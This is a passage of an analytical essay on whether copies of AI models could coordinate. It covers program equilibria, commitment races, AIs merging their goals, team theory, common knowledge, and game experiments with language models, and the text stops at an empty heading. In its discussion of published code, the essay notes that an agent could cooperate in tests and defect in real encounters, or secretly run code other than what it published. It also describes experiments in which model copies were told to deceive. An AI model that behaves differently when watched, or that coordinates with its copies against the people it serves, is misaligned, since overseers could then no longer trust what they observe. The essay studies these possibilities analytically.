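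When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 10% chance of being the last, so a chain contains nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies that move, so the two real players always cooperate with each other. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4. One that defects half the time averages about 2.4. Both do worse than a program that always cooperates, which gets 3.

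Avoiding proofs makes Oesterheld's program slightly exploitable. A constant defector exploits it one time in ten, whereas nobody can exploit FairBot. But Oesterheld's program works even if nobody understands the other program well enough to prove anything about it. Cooper and colleagues point out that a large neural network may be such a program.

Simulation is harder with three or more programs, because if each program runs two others, and each of those runs two more, the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. The programs can then reach almost any outcome that is possible in a program game. Without shared random numbers, simulation can still produce cooperation in some games of three or more players, but not every outcome that text comparison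 can.

### Experiments with toy programs and language models

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They used eight simple programs, including the limited FairBot, and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Each program received the probabilities that it was facing each of the eight, and cooperated only if it was confident enough that the other deserved cooperation.

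Cooperation became possible at a sharp threshold of information. When the programs required 80% confidence, information that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program left mutual defection as the only equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs spread. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed the information to remove 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed it to remove all of it. The exact figures depend on the eight programs. But if such thresholds are common, copies may have an advantage over strangers, because they know a lot about each other before reading any code.

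People have struggled to write programs that make good use of another program's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models may do better, since they can read code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the test, was right 84% of the time even after the experimenters replaced all the informative names in the code with meaningless ones.

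Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies simply to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and the copies could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next one. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of how the three types would spread, a population of honest copies and a population of deceptive copies were each stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the copies told simply to maximise their score took over.

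These results provide little evidence about commitment through readable code, because players in a repeated game can also reward and punish each other for past moves. The programs that the copies wrote examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. By the end, many programs for the prisoner's dilemma used a variant of tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move.

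Glass replaced code with ordinary prose. Nine strategies, each a short document, had to decide whether to share a sum of 60 equally with another strategy or keep all of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and worked out what the deciding strategy would do. Each strategy in a pair decided once, so the two rounds together formed a prisoner's dilemma. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with those that would share with it, scored highest, at 59.1. The strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and the one that never shared scored 40.4. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions.

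When Mirror met itself, both sharing and keeping were consistent with its document, as they seemed to be for FairBot. Claude chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge, not the strategy, so two agents without such a judge might not reach the same result. The judge also made sure each player followed its published strategy, which real agents would have to arrange for themselves.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

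An agent could show others a cooperative program and then run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other player sees, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies (where players do not choose programs at random) are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Reading code therefore helps only to the extent that players can't secretly replace it.

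Testing the other agent does not fully solve the problem. An agent that can tell a test from a real encounter could cooperate in every test and defect in the real encounter. For the same reason, simulating the other agent works only if it behaves in the simulation as it would in reality.

Copies of a language model would have an unusual advantage because each already has the other's parameters and would need only the other's context to run a good simulation. The context is mostly text, which is far easier to read than billions of numbers. But a copy would have to know that it had seen the whole context, with no hidden instructions, and that nobody had trained the other copy further. Even a complete context might not reveal what the other copy would do in a new situation. Levine notes that engineers can often follow a model's thinking only by reading the text it writes while reasoning.

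An agent that can copy itself could keep a promise itself while letting another copy break it. A person who breaks a contract has one body, which the police can find, whereas software could start a new copy in another country. A reliable commitment would have to cover every copy the agent could start, or at least every resource those copies could use.

### Dividing the gains

Even players who can read each other's code perfectly have too many possible agreements to choose from. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce almost any division of payoffs. The players must be able to reach the division by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary, and each must get at least as much as she could guarantee herself if the others tried to minimise her payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself a payoff of 1 by defecting.

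The two copies, North and South, could submit programs that recognise each other, with North's program cooperating and South's tossing a coin to decide whether to cooperate or defect. North would get 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5, and South would get 3 or 5, for an average of 4. If either copy submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and the copy that switched would get at most 1. The unequal deal is therefore stable. It is also efficient, because any deal that gave North more would give South less.

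| What the programs do | North gets | South gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| North cooperates, South tosses a coin | 1.5 | 4 |
| North tosses a coin, South cooperates | 4 | 1.5 |

All four rows are program equilibria. Exact copies in identical positions would probably settle on 3 each, because any reason one could think of to claim more would apply equally to the other. But if South's factory is larger or South needs the deal less, the copies may disagree about what is fair.

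South might try to settle the matter by submitting its program first. If North reads it before choosing, North's best response is to accept 1.5, since refusing would leave it with at most 1. But North has the same idea, and if both hurry to submit programs that demand 4, neither program recognises the other, so both defect and each copy gets 1.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this situation a commitment race. He worries that agents will commit before they have thought about the consequences, because waiting lets the other side commit first. The copies in the example lose only a few doses of vaccine, but two military powers with incompatible commitments could end up at war. Greater intelligence does not obviously help, because each agent still wants to commit before the other, however fast both think.

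An agent could protect itself with a policy of refusing unfair demands, no matter when the other side made them. If others can see this policy, they have no reason to race to make their demands first. The policy fails if the two sides disagree about which demands are unfair. It is close to the updateless reasoning that would make people ignore the postal worker's predictions in Oesterheld's example. Superrationality gives copies another reason for restraint, but that reason weakens as the copies diverge.

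The people who deploy the agents could also make failure less harmful. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on changes to a game that leave none of these people worse off, even if nobody can predict how the agents will play. For example, two companies might have their agents bargain exactly as before, but replace the most destructive response to a breakdown with a milder one. This would limit the damage from a failed negotiation without settling who gets what.

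### Merging into a single agent

Wei Dai, who expects firms staffed by copies to outgrow human firms, has proposed a more radical solution, which is for AIs to merge. If each AI has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the AI wants it, two AIs could combine their functions, for instance by adding them with agreed weights, and become one agent that maximises the result. That agent would have no conflicting aims and no treaty to enforce. People can't do this because nobody can rewrite two people's desires into a single set.

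Dai presented the idea partly as a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who hoped that AIs would keep using laws to preserve peace among themselves and that the same laws would benefit humans. Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. Hanson doubted that matching values would be enough for good coordination, because many other things affect it. Dai answered that designers can create many more kinds of mind than evolution could, that some of these minds must be much better at coordinating than humans, and that competition would favour them.

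Hanson's doubt seems justified if the merged AI runs as many separate copies, since they would share a goal but not all their knowledge. Dai's answer gives a reason to expect AIs to get better at coordinating, but not to expect them to do so by merging. Competition can also reward an agent that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing, so the merging AIs would need a way to prevent cheating. The two AIs might build the merged agent together, inspect every part of it, and only then hand over their resources.

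The agents would also have to know what their goals were. A neural network's goal, if it has one, may be spread through its parameters so that nobody can separate it from the rest. Dai suggested that AIs might isolate the relevant parts of their networks and average the outputs, and that AIs with separable goals might outcompete those without. Both suggestions are speculative, and the first would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now.

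Critics have also objected that AIs that merge still have to bargain over the weights. Dai thinks enforcing agreements is usually the larger problem. Suppose country A would win a war against country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would gain by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten results. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, so B's chance of being conquered would rise from 90% to 99%. If A could bind itself to respect the roll, each country would save $1 trillion. The example assumes that they agree on A's chance of winning. If A thinks it is 0.9 and B thinks it is 0.5, they also have to bargain over how many of the ten results go to A.

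Choosing weights can be difficult even when everyone knows the facts. Suppose a merged AI has 100 computers, and each can produce either two points for North's goal or one point for South's. If the weights were equal, or South's were anything less than twice North's, the AI would use all 100 computers for North's goal. If South's weight were more than twice North's, it would use them all for South's. At exactly twice, it would have no preference. The two could instead agree in advance to split the computers, or toss a coin to decide whose goal got the larger weight. Copies that started with 50 computers each might readily accept an equal split or a fair coin, but a copy that had acquired 90 of the 100 before the talks began would have little reason to.

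## Coordination among agents that want the same thing

Copies with a shared goal have nothing to bargain over, but they still have to decide who does what, and each usually knows something the others don't. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem for decades, and their theorems apply to any agents that meet the assumptions, however intelligent.

### One payoff and different information

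The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out the theory of teams in a 1972 book. They define a team as a group whose members all want the same result but act separately on different information, and for whom communicating may take time or other resources. Holmström's ten partners are not a team by this definition, because each wants more pay for less work. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe team members as following strategies that a central authority has worked out for them.

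Suppose two copies, North and South, each run the hospitals of one region, and both want to treat as many patients as possible across both regions. Each region has an outbreak with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and each copy knows only whether its own region has one. They share one medical plane. If exactly one copy calls the plane, it treats 10,000 patients if that copy's region has an outbreak and 4,000 if it doesn't. The plane stays on the ground if neither copy calls it, or if both do, because their orders conflict.

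| Rule | Patients treated on average |
|---|---|
| Each copy calls if its own region has an outbreak | 5,000 |
| North always calls and South never does | 7,000 |
| North tells South whether it has an outbreak; North calls if it does, and South calls if it doesn't | 8,500 |
| One decision-maker sees both regions and sends the plane | 8,500 |

Under the sensible-sounding first rule, the plane takes off only when exactly one region has an outbreak, which happens half the time. The second rule is the best possible without messages, even though it ignores everything the copies have learned. If North can send a one-word message, the copies do as well as a single decision-maker who knows everything, and South never has to report its situation.

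The message would allow 1,500 more patients to be treated. If waiting for it delayed the plane so much that 2,000 fewer patients got treatment, the copies should act without it. They would then fall short of perfect cooperation even though neither had made a mistake.

Marschak and Radner pointed out that a team's best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because if one member could improve the result by departing from the plan, it wouldn't be the best. But a team can also be in an equilibrium that is far from the best. If both copies follow the first rule, neither can raise the average above 5,000 by changing its rule alone. They both have to change to reach 7,000.

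### How hard it is to find the best plan

With one plane and two regions, we can check every rule by hand. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies how quickly the work grows in larger problems. In its model, the world moves between a finite number of states, partly at random. At each step, every agent observes something about the current state and then acts. The agents' actions together influence the next state and determine a single reward for the team. The problem is to decide whether any joint plan would earn at least a given total reward, on average, within a fixed number of steps.

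Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. A problem is in the class NEXP if a computer can check a correct guess at its answer in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no method can solve them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a widely believed conjecture is true, the worst cases take even longer than exponential time.

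A single controller that sees the whole state can find the best plan in polynomial time. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is harder, but known methods still solve it in exponential time. Dividing control among separate agents therefore makes planning harder than incomplete information alone does.

Suppose two agents each see a red or green light at each of ten steps, and press one of two buttons after each light. A complete plan for one agent has to name a button for every sequence of lights it might have seen so far. There are 2,046 such sequences, so each agent has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible plans, and the number of pairs of plans has 1,232 digits. An agent acting alone also has 2²⁰⁴⁶ plans, but it doesn't have to search through them. It can work out how likely each state of the world is after any sequence of lights, then work backwards from the last step to find the best button for each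 situation separately. With two agents, the best button for one depends on what the other would press after each sequence it might have seen, so they have to choose their whole plans together.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman describe a simple version of it in a shorter paper with the same title. A square board is about a million squares wide, and rules set which types of tile may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, who then names a type of tile for it. The agents lose a point if they are shown the same square and name different types, or if they are shown adjacent squares and name types that may not be neighbours. To be sure of never losing, both must answer from the same legal tiling of about a trillion squares. The game has a short description, because 80 coin tosses are enough to pick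 both squares, but deciding whether a perfect plan exists means deciding whether the whole board can be legally tiled.

This limits a superintelligence too, since the theorem covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. But it describes only how fast the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, and the planning problems that copies actually meet may be much easier. Finding a plan that is guaranteed to be close to the best is just as hard in the worst case, but a planner can often find a good plan without that guarantee. Human teams face the same problem with less ability to calculate, so the theorem is a better reason to doubt that copies would cooperate perfectly than to doubt that they would cooperate better than people.

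Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified kinds of team problem that are easier to solve. Some problems in which the team has a definite goal can be solved exactly in polynomial time. There is also a tractable method for teams whose members share what they know about the state at every step, even if the information takes one step to arrive. But sharing at every step may be impractical. In an example from Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, two robots push a box together and lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any kind of problem they considered, probably because the agents then also have to plan when to communicate and what to say.

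### Knowing what the others know

Sometimes agents need to know what their partners know, as well as the facts. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) illustrates this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Each knows that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because her forehead might be clean, and then Bob would see no mud.

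Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice then realises that Bob must see mud on her forehead, since otherwise he would have said yes. Bob reasons the same way, so when their father asks again, both say yes. Both children already knew that at least one of them was muddy, but without the announcement neither could have worked out that their own forehead was.

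A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses use a problem about two generals to show that some joint actions require common knowledge. The generals' divisions camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too.

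General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, so A has to confirm receiving it, and the same problem arises after every further message.

No scheme can solve this problem. Suppose some scheme worked, and choose the one that needs the fewest messages to arrive. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. The scheme never lets a general attack alone, so the other general must attack even if the last message gets lost. A scheme without that message would therefore also work, which contradicts the choice of the scheme with the fewest. A scheme with no messages can't work either, because the generals started without a plan.

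The proof does not depend on how well the generals think or how much they trust each other, so copies of a superintelligence in their position would have the same difficulty. But an AI can avoid this difficulty by making the plan before it copies itself. Halpern and Moses note that processors can have common knowledge of anything they are sure to have received before they joined the system. If an AI decides to act at noon on Tuesday and then copies itself, every copy knows the plan and knows that the others know it. The plan cannot depend on anything the copies learn later unless they can tell each other about it.

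Uncertainty about how long a message takes can also prevent common knowledge, even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses consider a message that arrives either immediately or after a fixed delay of, for example, one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. If every message took exactly one second, they would have common knowledge after one second. They would also have it if they shared a clock and the sender wrote the time on the message.

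Real computer systems always have some uncertainty about timing, so they can never gain common knowledge of anything new in the strict sense. They still coordinate well, because few tasks require everyone to act at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses define a weaker kind of common knowledge that is enough for agents to act within a short time of each other. The remaining risk is that a copy acts on old information during that interval. For example, when a database with several sites records a transaction, the sites' records may briefly be inconsistent, and a copy could consult a site that has not yet been updated.

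The generals could also settle for a high probability of success. If A decides to attack and sends five messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that none gets through is 1 in 100,000.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) seems to show that even a very small chance of communication failure can ruin coordination. It analyses two players who have to play one of two coordination games when only one of them learns which game it is.

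The enemy is usually strong but sometimes weak, and only General A finds out which. If the enemy is weak, A's computer sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 in 100 chance of getting lost. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer sent and decides whether to attack. If both attack a weak enemy, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy loses 2, and one who holds back gets 0.

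If B receives nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, so B holds back. Now suppose that A's computer sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. B is therefore slightly more likely than not to have received nothing and to hold back. A's expected payoff from attacking is at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.5, so A holds back too. If B's computer received one message and sent one confirmation, B has the same reason to fear that the confirmation got lost and that A will hold back. The same argument applies after any number of messages, so neither general attacks even if 50 have arrived.

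Later work tested how much this result depends on the details. *Faulty Communication* found that it also holds when messages are timed more realistically and when there are more than two players. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, which lets them coordinate if messages fail rarely enough.

The military version contains a conflict of interest because each general counts only their own division's losses. Suppose instead that two copies command the divisions and both care about the total. A attacks whenever the enemy is weak, and B attacks whenever it has received at least one message. When the enemy is weak, this plan gains 2 with probability 0.99 and loses 2 with probability 0.01, an average of 1.96. If A receives no confirmation, it should still attack, because holding back would risk leaving B to attack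 alone. With these numbers, copies with a shared goal would have reason to hold back only if a lone attack lost them more than 198.

A shared goal therefore removes most of the loss in this game, but not all of it, because holding back in every case is still an equilibrium. If each copy expected the other to hold back, neither would attack, so they also need a common understanding of which plan they are following.

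### When identical agents need different roles

Copies that are exactly alike have no basis for deciding which of them does what when a task requires them to do different things. Choosing a leader is a simple case. According to the lecture notes *Leader election*, Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that processors connected in a ring cannot choose one of themselves as leader if they start without distinct identities.

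The proof applies to deterministic processors, which always do the same thing in the same state. They all start in the same state and send the same messages, so each receives the same messages, makes the same calculation and ends the round in the same state as the others. This repeats in every round, so if one processor ever declares itself leader, all of them do. More intelligence doesn't help, because every processor still reaches the same conclusion. Another set of notes, also called *Leader Election*, points out that the arrangement of the network matters. In a star, for example, the central processor has more connections than the rest and can become the leader.

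Copies that can make random choices can divide some of the work without communicating. Suppose n copies each independently choose one of n equally important tasks at random. The chance that a particular copy misses a particular task is 1 − 1/n, so the chance that they all miss it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. On average, the copies cover a share 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the tasks.

| Copies and tasks | Share of tasks covered on average |
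|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 64% |

If thirty copies each pick one of thirty tasks independently and at random, about eleven tasks are left undone on average, while some copies duplicate each other's work. With equal numbers of copies and tasks, the average share of tasks covered never falls below about 63%, but only if every task is equally likely to be chosen. Copies of a language model usually have the same preferences, so their random choices may cluster on the same tasks. If two copies each pick the first of two tasks with probability 90%, they cover only 59% of the tasks on average. A later section describes coding agents that had a similar problem when they chose the same name for a branch, a separate line of changes to shared software.

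Thirty copies can divide thirty tasks without discussion if each has a different number from 1 to 30, so that copy 7 takes task 7. A plan made before copying can't by itself assign these numbers, because it is the same for every copy. Whoever starts the copies can give each one its number. Otherwise, each copy can draw a random number between 1 and a trillion, post it where the others can read it, and use its rank as its number. The chance that any two of the thirty draw the same number is less than one in two billion.

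Developers who train copies together may not notice that the copies need labels to tell them apart. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two self-driving taxis that each choose between two groups of passengers. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. If both taxis must follow the same rule and have no labels, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which yields 1.5 on average.

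Retraining only one of the taxis would not help, because whichever group it chooses, the other taxi's coin makes it right half the time. Emmons and colleagues prove a general result. If a team with a common payoff trains one rule for all its members until no small change to that rule improves the result, then no member can improve the result by changing its own behaviour alone, even drastically. To see why, suppose one member could improve the result by switching to some action. If every member instead switched to that action with a tiny probability, two would almost never switch at once, and the result would improve when just one did. A small change to the common rule would then improve the result, which contradicts the assumption that no such change exists.

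Two members who change together may still do better. If one taxi begins to favour going to work, even slightly, the other should always go home, and they can then specialise completely, so divergence between copies is useful here. Emmons and colleagues generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions each. In 36% to 60% of the games, depending on their size, the best common rule they found required random choices, so letting the players differ could improve the result. The games were small and artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real teams would benefit.

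Copies without labels may do best to avoid complicated plans. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b in only 39% of attempts. They should all choose a unless one of them has been designated to choose b.

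### Delay, bandwidth and the advantages of copies

However intelligent the copies are, distance delays communication between them. A signal in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so it takes about a tenth of a second to cover the 20,000 km along the surface between opposite sides of the Earth. A question and its answer take twice as long. People hardly notice a delay of a fifth of a second, but an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person could do as much thinking in that time as the person does in more than three minutes. The faster copies think, the more decisions they have to make before news from a distant copy reaches them. Putting all the copies in one building would shorten the delay between them, but not the delay between the building and the places where they want to act.

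A copy could in principle send another copy its entire working state, whereas a person can only describe a memory. Beckmann and Butlin's figures for Llama 3 70B imply that each earlier token in a conversation contributes 640 links of 128 numbers each, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens has a working state of at least 650 million numbers. At two bytes per number, a connection carrying ten billion bits per second could transfer it in about a second. Sending the text instead would take less than a thousandth of a second, but the receiving copy would then have to process it again.

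A transferred state is useful only if both copies interpret the numbers the same way. Further training that changes one copy's parameters can make their interpretations differ, and the copies may then have to rely on language. Combining memories is also harder than copying them. If North loads South's working state, it gains South's memory of the conversation but loses its own, because there is no simple way to combine the two sets of numbers. Text is less complete but easier to combine, since North can read South's notes after its own. If copies have very similar concepts, as Sotala expects, the notes should also be easy to follow.

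A shared memory would be better still. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors base all their knowledge on one common memory, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. Copies that work from one shared file come close to this, but each has to keep rereading the file and may miss a change if it acts between readings.

Copies can easily send each other messages, but the recipients have to read them. If 1,000 copies each write one page an hour for all the others, each has 999 pages to read, and the group reads almost a million pages an hour. Ten times as many copies would have about a hundred times as much to read in total. The copies could reduce the load by forming groups of ten, in which one copy condenses the group's ten pages into one and passes it on to the next level. No copy then reads more than ten pages at any level, but the single page left after three levels has room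 for only a thousandth of what the copies wrote.

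## Experiments in which copies of a model have different interests

The theorems about teams apply to agents that all want the same result. Copies of a language model often have different goals, because they serve different users, work on different tasks or receive separate scores. Some researchers have copies play simple games for points, which makes cooperation easy to measure but doesn't show how the copies would behave with more at stake. Others have copies share software or a limited resource, which is closer to how people use the models. In these experiments, it is harder to tell whether a failure came from conflicting aims or something else.

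### Telling a model that it faces itself

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round public goods game to test whether a model cooperates more if it believes that the other player is the same model. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so every point a player contributes gives each player 0.8 points.

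If both players contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points, and if neither contributes, each keeps 10. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 8 and the other gets 18. These payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Long and Teplica had OpenAI's GPT-4o play against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick play against Alibaba's Qwen3. In some games they told each model only that it was playing against "another AI agent". In others they told it, falsely, that it was playing against itself. They also told a model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination.

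They then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, partly because the original version repeated the rules and the opponent's name in every round. Sonnet 4 had sometimes treated these reminders as suspicious, and in one game it counted seven of them. The new version left out the reminders and no longer asked the models to explain their choices. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it believed it was facing itself.

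| Model | Original, both told to help the group | Original, both told to be selfish | Reworded, both told to help the group | Reworded, both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the original version, the belief made group-minded models contribute less and selfish ones contribute more. Long and Teplica suggest that group-minded models may have become wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. They consider the two versions broadly consistent, but this seems doubtful, since most of the effect in the table disappeared when the wording changed.

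Neither version involved real copies, so Long and Teplica also had four copies of each model play together, 50 games at a time. Some of the earlier results reversed. When told that they were playing against themselves, copies of Sonnet 4 with instructions to help the group contributed up to 2.5 points more, as did selfish copies of Qwen3, while selfish copies of Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier. Being told this made no significant difference to GPT-4o. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

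A model's name therefore seems to affect cooperation, but not in a predictable direction. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested responded more consistently, probably because the prompts stated how similarly the two players made decisions, which a name doesn't convey. The wording still affected some models, which cooperated less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity.

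Kundu and colleagues also let models read each other's answers and explanations and judge for themselves how similar they were. The models cooperated more reliably than when they were given a similarity score. But they tended to rate the other player as very similar even when it was a different model, so an opponent that behaves differently might be able to exploit them.

Knowing that the other player is a copy seems to help more when interests don't conflict. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models that learned they were playing an identical copy did better both when the game rewarded matching choices and when it rewarded different ones.

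### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This makes them better at mathematics and planning, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that it did not make them better at cooperating. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute to its pool. The experimenters again multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. If all seven joined the same group, a contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent who gave it.

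Members of one of the groups could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal, so the results give some indication of what the models pursue when they aren't told what to pursue.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
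|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Of the four models, only o1 and o3-mini, both from OpenAI, are reasoning models. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model mostly gave rewards.

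Copies of o1-mini contributed less and less until they gave nothing. One of them explained that the others had been contributing around 10 tokens, so it would earn the most by contributing 0. It treated the others' contributions as fixed, as Holmström's partners do, although the others were copies that could easily reach the same conclusion. The agents saw only anonymous records of each other's play, so it may have had no reason to suspect that the others were copies.

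The title overstates the case against reasoning. On average, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, although its agents earned less per round at high reasoning effort than at low. To save money, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game only once for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort, so those figures could easily change if someone repeated the experiment.

Results from newer models don't support a simple rule either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%.

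Affonso describes a steep fall in cooperation across generations of OpenAI models, starting from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini. But the models with the lowest rates are small, and the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Cooperation rose across Google's models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's large models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%. The developer's training seems to matter more than how well a model reasons. These rates combine games against copies, other models and fixed strategies, so they measure a model's general tendency to cooperate, not how it treats its copies.

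The last round shows whether a model cooperates when nobody can punish it for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini's behaviour looks like calculated reciprocity, which would keep a group of copies cooperating only as long as they expected to meet again.

According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 adjusted their play to the other player's strategy more than non-reasoning models did. They also always cooperated in a game where cooperating was in each player's own interest, while the non-reasoning models did not always do so. Better reasoning therefore seems to make models follow incentives more closely, and whether they cooperate depends on the incentives.

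### Ten thousand games between copies

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma only against copies of themselves, with 10,000 pairs in all. The payoffs were penalties of 2 each if both players cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the other lost 10.

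Han and colleagues then multiplied all the penalties by the same number, trying ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. Like restating a price in cents instead of dollars, this doesn't change which choice is better for anyone, so in theory it shouldn't change how anyone plays.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
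| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

Grok changed from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. The language of the prompt also affected the results, but the comparison is imperfect because the Chinese and Arabic versions told the models to maximise a reward while listing penalties.

Each prompt also included either "You are cooperative" or its selfish counterpart. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more often at every scale when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At the two smallest scales, Qwen3's cooperation rate was 91 percentage points higher. Some models may have misunderstood the penalties, since Han and colleagues checked that the software scored the game correctly but not that the models understood it.

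These results make it hard to say how cooperative any of the older or newer models is with its copies, because a model's cooperation rate may differ between strategically identical versions of a game. A change of units would presumably not confuse a superintelligence, so the experiment is more useful for interpreting other experiments than for learning about superintelligence.

### Three copies with incompatible orders

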